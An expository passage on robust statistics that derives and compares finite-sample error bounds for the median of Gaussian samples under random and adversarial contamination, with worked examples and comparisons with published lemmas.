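# How far corrupted samples can move the median: error bounds for Gaussian data and their use in learning and bandit algorithms

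## Gaussian samples, an adversary and the median

Robust statistics studies estimation from data that is partly wrong. Its simplest problem is to estimate the centre of a distribution when an unknown share of the samples is corrupted by a faulty instrument, a clerical error or a person with an interest in the result. The median, the middle value of the sorted samples, solves this problem well when the uncorrupted samples come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). How far the corrupted samples can shift the median depends on their share, the number of samples and what the person corrupting them knows. Algorithms that choose between options using unreliable rewards, or that combine results from many computers, use bounds on this shift to set their margins of error.

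Suppose a laboratory measures one quantity ten times and reads 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The mean and median are both 5.0. If a typing error turns the 4.8 into 1,000, the mean jumps to 104.52, while the median moves to 5.05. If the error had produced a million instead, the mean would have passed 100,000 and the median would still be 5.05, because the median depends on how many readings lie on each side of it and hardly at all on how far away they are.

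Changing one sample shifts the mean by the size of the change divided by n, the number of samples. Since the change can be any size, a single bad value can make the error of the mean arbitrarily large, as Kamath (2025) points out in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*. Bounded data limit this error. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, analysed data such as vote shares, where every entry lies between 0 and 1, and found that the ordinary mean is then as good as any estimator up to constant factors. If the range is wide, however, the error can still be large. Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, give the example of academic salaries between zero and a million dollars, where corrupting a tenth of the answers can move the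 mean by roughly 100,000 dollars, enough to hide the differences a surveyor is looking for.

### Quantiles and the Gaussian

The median of an odd number of samples is the middle one in sorted order. For an even number, it is the average of the middle two, as with the ten readings, whose median was 5.05.

The median is one of a family. The q-quantile of a distribution is the smallest value t such that a sample falls at or below t with probability at least q, and the median is the quantile at q = 1/2. For a list of samples the definition is the same, with the fraction of the list in place of the probability. (On an even-sized list this picks the lower of the two middle values and not their average. The bounds do not suffer, since an interval that contains both middle values also contains the average.)

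A Gaussian distribution has two parameters, the mean μ and the standard deviation σ. Subtracting μ from a Gaussian variable and dividing by σ gives a standard Gaussian variable, whose density is φ(x) = e^(−x²/2)/√(2π) and whose distribution function Φ(x) is the area under φ to the left of x. The q-quantile of the original Gaussian is μ + σΦ⁻¹(q). By symmetry Φ(0) = 1/2, so the median of a Gaussian equals its mean. The sample median can therefore be used to estimate μ.

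Gaussian quantiles are closer together near the mean than in the tails. The 0.6-quantile is 0.25σ above the mean, the 0.9-quantile is 1.28σ above and the 0.99-quantile is 2.33σ above. Near the mean, moving up past a small fraction η of the samples raises the value by about ησ/φ(0), or 2.5ησ. An adversary who can push the median past a few per cent of the samples therefore changes it by only a small fraction of σ.

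The median resists corrupted samples, but it is less accurate than the mean when the data are clean. In large Gaussian samples, its standard error is about 1.25σ/√n, compared with σ/√n for the mean, so it needs about 57 per cent more samples to reach the same accuracy.

### Breakdown at one half

If someone replaces the four lowest of the ten earlier readings with 1,000, the median rises to 5.25. If they also replace a 5.0, it rises to 502.65. The share of bad data at which an estimator fails like this is its breakdown point. The MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) define it as the largest fraction of samples that can change arbitrarily while the estimate stays within fixed limits. By that definition, the breakdown point is 0 for the mean and 4/10 for the median of ten readings. In general, the median's is 1/2 − 1/n for even n and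 1/2 − 1/(2n) for odd n. *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) instead uses the smallest fraction that causes failure, which is 1/n for the mean and 1/2 for the median. The difference between the two definitions shrinks to zero as n grows.

No estimator that follows shifts does better than the median here. Following shifts means that adding a constant to every sample adds the same constant to the estimate. The proof in the MIT notes is by contradiction. Suppose that for some list of samples, such an estimator's estimate stayed between −M and M however half of the entries were changed. If 3M is added to every entry, the estimate must stay between 2M and 4M however half of the shifted entries are changed. A list that takes half its entries from the original and the other half from the shifted copy is a half-corrupted version of both, so its estimate would have to be at most M and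 at least 2M, which is impossible.

The condition about shifts is needed because an estimator that returns 5 for every dataset never breaks down. Davies and Gather note that knowing the possible range in advance is enough to reach a breakdown point of 1.

The limit also has a statistical version, which the lecture notes *Robust Statistics* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026) give in a few lines. Suppose two distributions have well-separated means and an adversary controls half the samples. Whichever distribution is the true one, the adversary can draw the corrupted half from the other, so the samples form the same even mixture in both cases. An algorithm that has to treat all samples alike therefore cannot tell which distribution is the true one. When more than half the samples are corrupted, an algorithm can still produce a short list of candidate means with one of them near the truth. Hopkins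 and colleagues remark that even a single sample known to be clean can then identify the right candidate.

The breakdown point is the fraction of corrupted samples at which the error can become unbounded. It doesn't give the size of the error at smaller fractions, and that size depends on how the samples are corrupted.

### Where the bad samples come from

Altschuler and colleagues use one formula to describe different kinds of adversary. Each observed sample is X = (1 − D)Y + DZ, where Y is the true sample, Z is a false value, and D is a coin flip that equals 1 with probability ε, the corruption fraction. The statistician sees Y unless D is 1, when Z replaces it. The adversaries differ in what D and Z may depend on.

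Under random contamination, the coin flips and the false values are independent of the true values. If the false values all come from one distribution Q, the data are independent samples from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the true distribution. The statistician knows nothing about Q. For example, a recording device in a drug trial might occasionally store a meaningless number, regardless of the patient's response.

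A prescient adversary still cannot choose which samples are corrupted, but it can choose the false values after seeing all the data, past and future. For example, an office might lose a random twentieth of its questionnaires in the post, and a clerk might read all the others before inventing the missing answers. Honest mistakes can also produce false values that depend on the true ones, as when a respondent gives a yearly salary where the form asks for a monthly one.

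The replacement adversary sees the true samples and then also chooses which to replace. Bateni and Dalalyan mention vote counts that constituencies report to a central office, with the results rigged in a few of them. A party that first looks at the honest counts and then alters those where it did worst is a replacement adversary. In machine learning, the corresponding case is data poisoning, where an attacker inspects a training set and plants malicious points in it. Under some definitions, this adversary can replace a fixed number of samples, εn. Others fix only the probability ε that each sample is replaced, so the number varies a little around εn.

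Each of these adversaries can do everything that the weaker ones can. An upper bound on the error against the replacement adversary therefore holds against all of them, and they can all cause any error that random contamination can. The extra freedom to choose the samples increases the median's bias by at most about a factor of two.

The names for these models are inconsistent. Most authors use "Huber contamination" only for the random kind and "strong contamination" for the replacement adversary, but Hopkins and colleagues use both names for the replacement adversary. Altschuler and colleagues call the random kind "oblivious", while Bateni and Dalalyan use that word for a model in which the positions of the outliers are fixed in advance.

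These models are useful even when nobody is tampering with the data. Real data are never exactly Gaussian, but if their distribution and a Gaussian assign every event probabilities that differ by at most ε, we can treat the data as Gaussian samples, each replaced with probability at most ε. An estimator that withstands the replacement adversary also withstands these replacements, given a small allowance for their random number.

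### Hoeffding's inequality for counts

The proofs bound the median by counting samples. If fewer than half of the samples lie above a value t, the median is at most t.

Let N be the number of successes in n independent trials, each with success probability p. Hoeffding's inequality for counts states that, for every t > 0,

P(N ≥ (p + t)n) ≤ e^(−2nt²),

and the same bound holds for P(N ≤ (p − t)n). Covering both directions at once doubles the right-hand side. Wassily Hoeffding published the inequality in 1963 for sums of any bounded independent variables, the form in which MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it; a count is the special case where every term is 0 or 1. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, describes that work as celebrated, and the literature on corrupted data leans on it constantly.

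In practice, one chooses the failure probability δ and solves for t. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ gives t = √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), with the natural logarithm. Among 1,000 clean Gaussian samples, the expected number below μ is 500. With δ = 0.01 split equally between the two directions, t is 0.051, so the count lies between 449 and 551 with probability at least 99 per cent. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million raises t only to 0.085. For the same δ, halving t requires four times as many samples.

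For clean data, this inequality bounds the error of a sample quantile. With probability at least 1 − δ, the q-quantile of the samples is no higher than the distribution's quantile at level q + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), and a matching statement holds from below. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) proves both by turning a question about the r-th smallest sample into one about a binomial count. The method also works for corrupted data. The inequality needs independence, which the false values may lack, but one can apply it to the true samples and the coin flips and then assume the worst about the false values.

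Hoeffding's inequality also shows that averages of bounded variables have tails like a Gaussian's. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall at least as fast as those of some Gaussian, meaning that for some s > 0, a sample lands further than x from the mean with probability at most 2e^(−x²/(2s²)), for every x > 0. Every Gaussian and every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian. The definition restricts the tails of the distribution but not its middle. For example, a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise is sub-Gaussian, with mean 0.3 and median 0, so a theorem for Gaussian medians needs further conditions to apply to sub-Gaussian data.

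### What a finite-sample bound contains

The textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*, by Diakonikolas and Kane, gives a typical finite-sample bound for the median of corrupted Gaussian samples. Such a bound holds at the actual sample size n, not only as n goes to infinity. If a replacement adversary controls a fraction ε < 1/3 of the samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the median is within a constant times (ε + √(log(1/δ)/n))σ of μ.

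The failure probability δ covers only bad luck in drawing the samples, and the bound has to hold against every strategy the adversary could use. For a given n, the chapter requires δ to be at least e^(−an) for some small constant a, because the random fluctuation in the counts and the corruption must together stay below one half.

Under random contamination, δ cannot be removed by bounding the average error instead, because that error can be infinite. If each of ten samples is corrupted independently with probability ε = 0.1, five or more are corrupted about once in 600 tries, and the false values can then move the median arbitrarily far. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that, for this reason, every estimator has infinite worst-case expected error at any sample size if the true value may lie anywhere on the line.

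The error has two parts, a sampling error and an unavoidable bias. The sampling error is a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n), so it shrinks as n grows. The bias is proportional to εσ for small ε and stays the same however many samples there are, because different true means can lead to the same corrupted data. Kamath calls this bias the "cost of contamination". Leaving constants aside, the two parts are equal when ε is about 1/√n. With 1 per cent corruption this happens at around 10,000 samples, where the roughly 100 bad samples add no more error than chance already does. Beyond that point, more data helps little, and cleaner data would help more. As ε approaches one half, the bias is no longer proportional to ε, because the adversary can push the median into the tails, where Gaussian quantiles lie far apart.

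### From Huber to finite samples

Peter Huber introduced the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ in a 1964 paper on estimating the centre of a contaminated Gaussian. Huber looked for the estimator with the best worst-case behaviour in large samples, and found that it was a compromise between the mean and the median. In *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, Hampel (1992) credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definition of what it means for a statistical model to be only approximately valid, and regards it as the founding work of robust statistics. Hampel introduced the breakdown point in a 1968 dissertation, and David Donoho and Huber gave it its simple finite-sample form in 1983.

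For decades theorists judged robust estimators mostly by breakdown points and by influence functions, which measure the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. Bounds on the error in terms of both ε and n became common only in the 2010s. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved what they believed to be the first such bound for Tukey's median, which generalizes the ordinary median to several dimensions. They also showed that no estimator can improve on its error by more than a constant factor. Kamath describes the median's guarantee in one dimension as folklore. In 2018 Altschuler and colleagues worked out the bias separately for each adversary and found that it was the same for random contamination as for the prescient adversary.

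## Random contamination: deriving the bound by counting

The bound on the median's error under random contamination has a short proof that uses only the Gaussian distribution function and Hoeffding's inequality. As before, Yᵢ is the true value of sample i, and Dᵢ is the independent coin flip that, with probability ε, replaces it with a false value. The true values have standard deviation 1. For a standard deviation of σ, every error in the result is multiplied by σ.

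### The proof

Choose a distance λ > 0 and consider the event that the median of the observed samples is μ + λ or more.

If the median is at least μ + λ, then at least half of the observed samples are too. When n is odd, the median and the samples above it make up more than half. When n is even, the larger of the middle two samples is at least μ + λ, and it and the n/2 − 1 samples above it make up exactly half.

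An observed sample can be that high for one of two reasons. It may be false, and then nothing limits its value. Or it is true and the Gaussian draw itself came out at μ + λ or more, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(λ). Let Lᵢ equal 1 if either reason applies to sample i, and 0 otherwise. This treats every false sample as a high one, which is the worst case for an upward error. Because the coin flip is independent of the true value,

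P(Lᵢ = 1) = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − Φ(λ)) = 1 − (1 − ε)Φ(λ).

The median can reach μ + λ only if the sum L₁ + … + Lₙ is at least n/2. Each Lᵢ depends only on its own coin flip and its own true value, so the terms are independent and the sum is a binomial count. Let t be the distance from the success probability up to one half:

t = 1/2 − P(Lᵢ = 1) = (1 − ε)Φ(λ) − 1/2.

If t is positive, a count of n/2 or more exceeds its expected value by at least tn, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

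P(median ≥ μ + λ) ≤ e^(−2nt²).

Solving the definition of t for λ gives λ = Φ⁻¹((1/2 + t)/(1 − ε)). The same argument with the signs reversed covers the event that the median is μ − λ or less. Adding the two probabilities completes the proof: for any t between 0 and 1/2 − ε, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²),

|median − μ| ≤ Φ⁻¹((1/2 + t)/(1 − ε)).

The limit on t is necessary because if t were 1/2 − ε or more, the fraction in the formula would be at least 1, where Φ⁻¹ is not finite, and no finite λ would work. A chosen failure probability δ corresponds to t = √(log(2/δ)/(2n)). The limit on t then requires a sample size n greater than 2 log(2/δ)/(1 − 2ε)².

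### A thousand readings, a tenth of them false

Suppose an instrument takes 1,000 readings whose errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a faulty memory card overwrites each reading with probability 0.1. We want a bound on the median's error that holds with 95 per cent probability, so n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

Here log(2/δ) is 3.69 and t is √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043. The fraction (1/2 + t)/(1 − ε) is 0.543/0.9 = 0.603, and the Gaussian quantile at that level is 0.26. The median is therefore within 0.26 of the true mean with probability at least 95 per cent.

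A true reading lies more than 0.26 above μ with probability 0.397. About 900 of the readings are true, so we expect about 357 of them to be that high. Adding the roughly 100 false ones gives 457. The median can be 0.26 too high only if this count reaches 500, which is 43 more than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of that is no more than 2.5 per cent. The same bound applies to the chance of the median being 0.26 too low.

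With unlimited data, the count would match its expected value exactly, so the threshold would be the point where the expected share is one half. This point is 0.14 above μ. Of the 900 true readings in every thousand, 44.4 per cent, or 400, are higher than this, and the 100 false ones bring the count to 500. So 0.14 of the total is bias, and the other 0.12 is sampling error.

If the memory card always writes enormous values, the normal approximation to the binomial puts the median's error below about 0.21 with probability 95 per cent. The bound of 0.26 is higher, partly because it allows for errors in both directions and partly because Hoeffding's inequality holds exactly at every sample size.

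### What the contamination may look like

The count does not depend on the false values, because the proof already covers the worst case for each one. They may come from a different distribution for every sample, and may depend on one another or on all the true values, including those of later samples. The bound therefore also holds for the prescient adversary, which is why Altschuler and colleagues found the same bias there as for random contamination.

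The probability of corruption may also vary from sample to sample. Hoeffding's inequality holds for independent trials with different success probabilities, with p as their average. If sample i is false with probability εᵢ, the average of the P(Lᵢ = 1) is 1 − (1 − ε)Φ(λ), where ε is the average of the εᵢ. For an instrument that records garbage for its first 100 readings and then works correctly for the other 900, this average is ε = 0.1. The same bound of 0.26 holds for the median of its readings, although they are not identically distributed.

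The proof does need corruption to be independent of a sample's true value. If someone overwrote mainly low readings, more than 90 per cent of the high ones would survive, and the formula would underestimate P(Lᵢ = 1).

### How the error depends on ε, n and δ

Setting t to zero leaves the bias,

b(ε) = Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))).

The level 1/(2(1 − ε)) exceeds one half by ε/(2(1 − ε)), which is about ε/2 for small ε. Near the centre, a Gaussian quantile moves by about 2.5 times the change in level, so the bias is about 1.25ε.

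The factor of one half in ε/2 arises because random contamination overwrites about as many samples above the median as below it. Replacing a sample above the median with a higher value doesn't move the median. Only the false values that replace samples below the median move it, and they are about half of the total.

A dataset in which all the false values are enormous has exactly this bias in the limit of large n, so the proof does not overstate what contamination can do to the median. (That no other estimator has a smaller worst-case bias takes a separate argument.)

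The sampling error is approximately t/((1 − ε)φ(b)). For small ε this is 2.5t, or

1.77 √(log(2/δ)/n).

The constant 1.77 matches the one given by the large-sample approximation for clean data. In large samples, the median of clean data is approximately Gaussian with a standard error of 1.25/√n, and the usual bound 2e^(−x²/2) on the chance that a standard Gaussian variable lands further than x from zero then gives the same 1.77. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a good constant because it is sharpest for counts with a success probability near one half, and a median always involves such a count.

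A version with explicit constants also follows. On the range from 1/2 to 3/4, the Gaussian quantile function curves upwards, so it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints, whose slope is 2.7. Hence the error is at most

2.7 (ε/2 + t)/(1 − ε)

whenever (1/2 + t)/(1 − ε) is at most 3/4. This has the familiar form of a constant times ε plus a constant times √(log(1/δ)/n). In the example it gives 0.28 where the exact formula gives 0.26.

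The bias and the sampling error are about equal when t = ε/2, which means

n = 2 log(2/δ)/ε².

The cruder rule n = 1/ε² leaves out the factor 2 log(2/δ), which is 7.4 at δ = 0.05. With 10 per cent corruption, the two parts are each about 0.14 at 738 samples. With 1 per cent corruption, they become equal only at about 74,000 samples. In both cases, a statistician who wants 95 per cent confidence can use about 7.4 times as much data as the cruder rule suggests before the bias becomes the larger part.

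At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.54 for 100 samples, 0.26 for 1,000, 0.18 for 10,000 and 0.15 for 100,000. It never falls below 0.14, however many samples are collected. With 1,000 samples, halving the corruption to 5 per cent lowers the bound to 0.18, as much as collecting ten times as many samples would.

Requiring more confidence raises the bound comparatively little. Reducing δ in the example from 0.05 to one in a million raises it from 0.26 to 0.39.

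### As ε approaches one half

The linear approximation 1.25ε is accurate only for small ε. The table gives the bias, its linear approximation, the full bound for 1,000 samples, and the smallest n for which the bound is finite, all for unit variance and δ = 0.05.

| ε | Bias | 1.25ε | Bound at n = 1,000 | Smallest n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.12 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 12 |
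| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 185 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 0.56 | 2.23 | 738 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 | 0.61 | none | 18,445 |

The bias is less than one standard deviation at 40 per cent corruption and only about two at 49 per cent. It stays this small because the share of true samples above the displaced median is (1 − 2ε)/(2(1 − ε)), which is close to 1 − 2ε when ε is near one half, and Gaussian tails are so thin that a point with even a very small share of samples above it is only a few standard deviations from the mean. The bias becomes infinite at one half, the breakdown point, but it grows very slowly as ε approaches that value. It is 2.06 standard deviations at ε = 0.49, 2.88 at 0.499 and 3.54 at 0.4999, so each tenfold reduction in the distance from ε to one half adds less than the one before.

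The sampling error grows much faster than the bias as ε increases. Samples are sparse in the tail, so a small miscount moves the median a long way. A change of 0.01 in t moves the bound by about 0.03 at ε = 0.1 and by about 0.07 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.49, the same change equals the whole margin between ε and one half, and the bound becomes infinite. The minimum sample size is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², so raising ε from 0.49 to 0.499 multiplies it by a hundred, to about 1.8 million. Someone with heavily corrupted data is therefore likely to run out of samples long before the bias becomes unmanageable.

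### Why the confidence has a ceiling

Since t must be less than 1/2 − ε, the failure probability in the bound cannot go below 2e^(−n(1 − 2ε)²/2). In the example, this minimum is 2e^(−320), which is too small to matter. With 100 samples and ε = 0.4, however, it is 0.27, so the bound gives no guarantee at the usual levels of confidence.

Some of this is a weakness of the method. For clean Gaussian data, the formula never gives a probability below 2e^(−n/2), even though the median's actual probability of exceeding λ approaches zero as λ grows.

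With random contamination, however, the failure probability does have a floor, because false samples can make up half the data by chance. Among 100 samples that are each false with probability 0.4, this happens about 2.7 per cent of the time, so no finite bound on the median's error can hold with more than 97.3 per cent confidence. In general, the probability that at least half the samples are false shrinks like e^(−cn), with c = ½ log(1/(4ε(1 − ε))). At ε = 0.4, c is 0.0204 and Hoeffding's inequality gives an exponent of 0.02, which is almost as good. At ε = 0.1 the gap is larger, with c at 0.51 and Hoeffding's exponent at 0.32.

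Switching to another estimator does not remove the ceiling. Suppose the true mean is either 0 or some huge number M, and the false values come from a Gaussian centred on the other value. In both cases, the density of each observed sample is at least ε times the sum of the two Gaussian densities, so the distributions of the whole dataset in the two cases overlap by at least (2ε)ⁿ. No estimate can be closer than M/2 to both means, so any estimator is wrong by at least M/2 with probability at least (2ε)ⁿ/2 in at least one of the two cases. M can be arbitrarily large.

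### Published versions of the bound

Altschuler and colleagues published two lemmas of this kind, one for random contamination and one for an adversary who also chooses which samples to corrupt. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem for corrupted Gaussian samples as part of its work on bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards. *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, 2023) bounds the quantiles of clean Gaussian samples to handle an adversary who replaces a fixed number of them. The table compares the results on the example with 1,000 samples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

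| Result | What decides which samples are false | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct count | Chance | 0.26 |
| Altschuler and colleagues, Lemma 6 | Chance | 0.36 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, Theorem 3 | Chance | 0.41 |
| Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy, counting step | An adversary, exactly 100 samples | 0.37 |
| Altschuler and colleagues, Lemma 7 | An adversary, about 100 samples | 0.50 |

Lemma 6 has the same proof as the direct count. The proof multiplies the sampling term t by 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.11 in the example, and the final statement rounds this factor up to 2 to simplify the formula. Without the rounding, the lemma also gives 0.26. Its advantage is that it applies to any distribution whose quantiles near the median are not too far apart, including the Gaussian.

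Lemma 7 deals with a harder problem, so a larger error is expected. The adversary can choose to overwrite only samples below the median, so that every false value moves it. This raises the bias in the example from 0.14 to 0.25, the Gaussian quantile at level 1/2 + ε. Altschuler and colleagues prove the lemma in two stages. They first apply Hoeffding's inequality to the number of false samples, which in the example is at most 145 with high probability. They then apply it to the true samples to find how far the median can rise if it moves past that many of them. Each stage needs its own margin for chance, and the two margins add up.

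A single count is enough here too. Let Lᵢ equal 1 if sample i is false or its true value is at least μ + λ, and 0 otherwise. If the pairs (Yᵢ, Dᵢ) are independent across samples, the probability that Lᵢ = 1 is at most ε + 1 − Φ(λ), however the adversary links the two events, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This lowers the 0.50 to 0.37.

### The theorem in CRIMED

Agrawal and colleagues state their theorem as a tail bound for the distance y by which the median's error exceeds the bias. For y between 0 and 1,

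P(median − μ ≥ b(ε) + y) ≤ 2e^(−ny²/s²),

with the same bound for errors in the other direction. The factor s, which they write s_ε, measures the spread of the median and depends on the corruption:

s_ε = [√(ε/(2 log(1/(1 − 2ε)))) + √((1 − 2ε)/(4 log((1 − ε)/ε)))] / ((1 − ε)φ(b(ε) + 1)).

It tends to 2.07 as ε goes to zero, is 4.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 20 at ε = 0.4, and goes to infinity as ε approaches one half. In the example, y is 0.27 after allowing for both directions. Adding the bias of 0.14 gives the total of 0.41.

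Most of the difference from 0.26 comes from the term φ(b + 1) in the denominator. To get a bound of the simple form e^(−ny²/s²), the proof needs a lower limit on how many true samples lie between b and b + y. For that limit, it uses the Gaussian density at b + 1, the lowest in the permitted range. In the example, that density is about half the density at b, where the median is. A smaller part of the difference comes from bounding the number of false samples and the number of high true samples separately.

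The restriction to y ≤ 1 comes from the same simplification, and it raises the number of samples needed for a finite bound. At ε = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 1,800 samples, compared with 185 for the direct count. The restriction also keeps the failure probability above a limit that decays exponentially in n, which the paper describes as a known limitation of robust estimators.

In return, the theorem makes the dependence on y explicit. Analyzing a bandit algorithm requires adding up the probabilities of large errors over thousands of rounds, and a bound of the form e^(−ny²/s²) is easy to sum. The paper uses the bound this way to analyze its algorithm, also called CRIMED.

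The paper presents the theorem as an improvement on Lemma 7, whose sampling term does not depend on ε, and on earlier bounds that hold only for ε well below 1/2. The first comparison is a little unfair to Altschuler and colleagues, because Lemma 7 concerns the stronger adversary and the theorem's natural counterpart is Lemma 6. For Gaussian data, both lemmas also hold for every ε below 1/2.

One step in the 2023 preprint's proof needs correcting. It is an inequality for the average of n coin flips that each come up 1 with probability ε, which the preprint credits to Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020), in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*. As the preprint prints it, the average exceeds ε by more than

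√((1 − 2ε) log(1/γ)/(4n log((1 − ε)/ε)))

with probability at most γ. As ε approaches one half, this distance tends to √(log(1/γ)/(8n)), which is half of what Hoeffding's inequality gives. A fair coin shows that it is too short. For γ = 0.01 the printed distance is 1.52 standard deviations, and the average of many fair coin flips exceeds its mean by that much about 6.5 per cent of the time, not 1 per cent. The correct distance is twice as long. Putting it into the proof would double s_ε and raise the total in the example from 0.41 to 0.69.

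Fortunately the theorem does not depend on this step. The direct count gives

P(median − μ ≥ b + y) ≤ e^(−2n(1 − ε)²(Φ(b + y) − Φ(b))²),

and for every ε between 0.01 and 0.49 and every y up to 1, the right-hand side is smaller than the theorem's bound with the original s_ε. The margin can be very large. At a total error of 0.41 in the example, the theorem limits the probability of an upward error to 1 in 40, while the direct count limits it to about 2 in 100 million. Anyone who needs numbers should use the direct count, and anyone who needs the simple exponential form can use the theorem as it stands.

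### Tails without a ceiling

Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy instead start from the fact that if an adversary replaces exactly εn samples, the median of the corrupted data must lie between the (1/2 − ε)- and (1/2 + ε)-quantiles of the original samples. They therefore only need to bound how far those two quantiles can stray from their Gaussian counterparts, which doesn't depend on what the adversary does. Their lemma states that for ε up to 1/4 and every distance y ≥ 0, the probability that either quantile strays by y or more is at most 2e^(−cny²), where c is a constant that does not depend on ε, n or y.

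For moderate y, the proof applies the same Hoeffding count as before to the clean samples. That step alone gives 0.37 in the example. For large y the count is too weak, because a probability can't exceed 1 and so t stops growing. The proof then uses the thin Gaussian tail instead. For the upper quantile to be more than y too high, at least a quarter of the clean samples must exceed y. There are at most 2ⁿ ways to choose that quarter, and each sample exceeds y with probability at most e^(−y²/2). The probability of this happening is therefore at most 2ⁿe^(−ny²/8), which is below e^(−ny²/16) once y is larger than about 3.3.

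The result holds at every confidence level because the number of replacements is fixed. An adversary limited to a quarter of the samples can never corrupt a majority. Under random contamination, there is always some chance that most samples are corrupted, so no proof could extend the tail bound to every y.

Minasyan and Zhivotovskiy need a bound on the whole tail because they estimate means in many dimensions by averaging medians over randomly perturbed directions. To control the error in all directions at once, they use the average of an exponential of the error, which a bound that stopped at some fixed distance would not control. They point out that earlier results, including those of Altschuler and colleagues, gave Gaussian-type tails only for small enough deviations.

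The lemma leaves the constant c unspecified. For moderate distances, the explicit expression in its proof gives a value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, because it uses the Gaussian density about four standard deviations from the centre. With a constant this small, the bound would guarantee nothing useful for 1,000 samples. The lemma therefore establishes the shape of the tail, but actual error margins have to come from the counting step in its proof.

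## An adversary who sees the samples before replacing them

Under random contamination, about half of the false values replace samples that were already above the median, where a higher value does not change the median. An adversary who can see the true values avoids this by replacing only samples below the median.

### The attack

In an example with 1,000 clean Gaussian samples of standard deviation 1, sorted in increasing order, the adversary first deletes 100 samples from below the median. Of the 900 that remain, 450 lie above the new median, so it is at about rank 550 in the clean data, 0.13 above the true mean. The adversary then adds 100 enormous values. The upper half now consists of these 100 values and the 400 highest clean samples, so the median is at about rank 600, 0.25 above the mean. Deleting a low sample moves the median up by half a rank and adding a high one moves it up by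 another half, so each replacement moves it by one rank.

In general, the median moves to the (1/2 + ε)-quantile of the true distribution. For a standard Gaussian, the bias is Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε), or about 2.51ε for small ε, compared with 1.25ε under random contamination.

The false values don't have to be large. Altschuler and colleagues analyse a version of the attack that places them all exactly at the (1/2 + ε)-quantile. With ε = 0.1, that is about a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, so no outlier test would reject any one of them.

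The attack doesn't need coordination either. Altschuler and colleagues replace each sample below the centre with probability 2ε and leave the others alone. In a survey of incomes, this happens if one in five people who earn less than the median claims to earn well above it and everyone else answers truthfully. The corruption fraction is then 0.1, and the reported median has the full bias.

### Changing one line of the count

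The counting proof for random contamination uses the independence of the coin flip and the true value in only one place, the probability that a sample is false or at least μ + λ. An adversary who replaces only low samples leaves none that are both false and truly high, so without independence the most that one can say is

P(Lᵢ = 1) ≤ ε + 1 − Φ(λ).

The distance from this probability up to one half is now t = Φ(λ) − 1/2 − ε, and the rest of the proof stays as it was. For any t between 0 and 1/2 − ε, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−2nt²),

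|median − μ| ≤ Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε + t).

If ε + t is at most 1/4, the error is also at most 2.7(ε + t). For a standard deviation of σ, both bounds are multiplied by σ, as before.

With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, t is again 0.043 and the bound is Φ⁻¹(0.643) = 0.37, compared with 0.26 for random contamination. The table compares the two bounds at other values of ε, with the same n and δ.

| ε | Bias, random samples | Bias, chosen samples | Bound, random samples | Bound, chosen samples |
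|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.58 |
| 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.64 | 2.23 | 2.45 |

Letting the adversary choose which samples to replace roughly doubles the bias, compared with random contamination, only when ε is small. The ratio of the two biases is 1.8 at ε = 0.1 and 1.2 at ε = 0.45. When ε is near one half, the share of the true distribution above the displaced median is about twice as large under random contamination as under chosen contamination, but in the thin Gaussian tail a factor of two in that share barely changes the median's position. Chosen contamination of a fraction ε does the same damage as random contamination of a fraction 2ε/(1 + 2ε), so 10 per cent of chosen samples are as harmful as about 17 per cent of random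 ones.

More data also stops helping sooner. The bias and the sampling error are about equal when t = ε, or n = log(2/δ)/(2ε²). At ε = 0.1, this is 184 samples, a quarter of the number for random contamination.

Altschuler and colleagues show that the attack really does this much harm. Their Lemma 8 covers whole families of distributions, but its proof works for the Gaussian itself. If n is at least log(1/δ)/(2ε²), then with probability at least 1 − δ the attack moves the median by at least

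Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε − √(log(1/δ)/(2n))).

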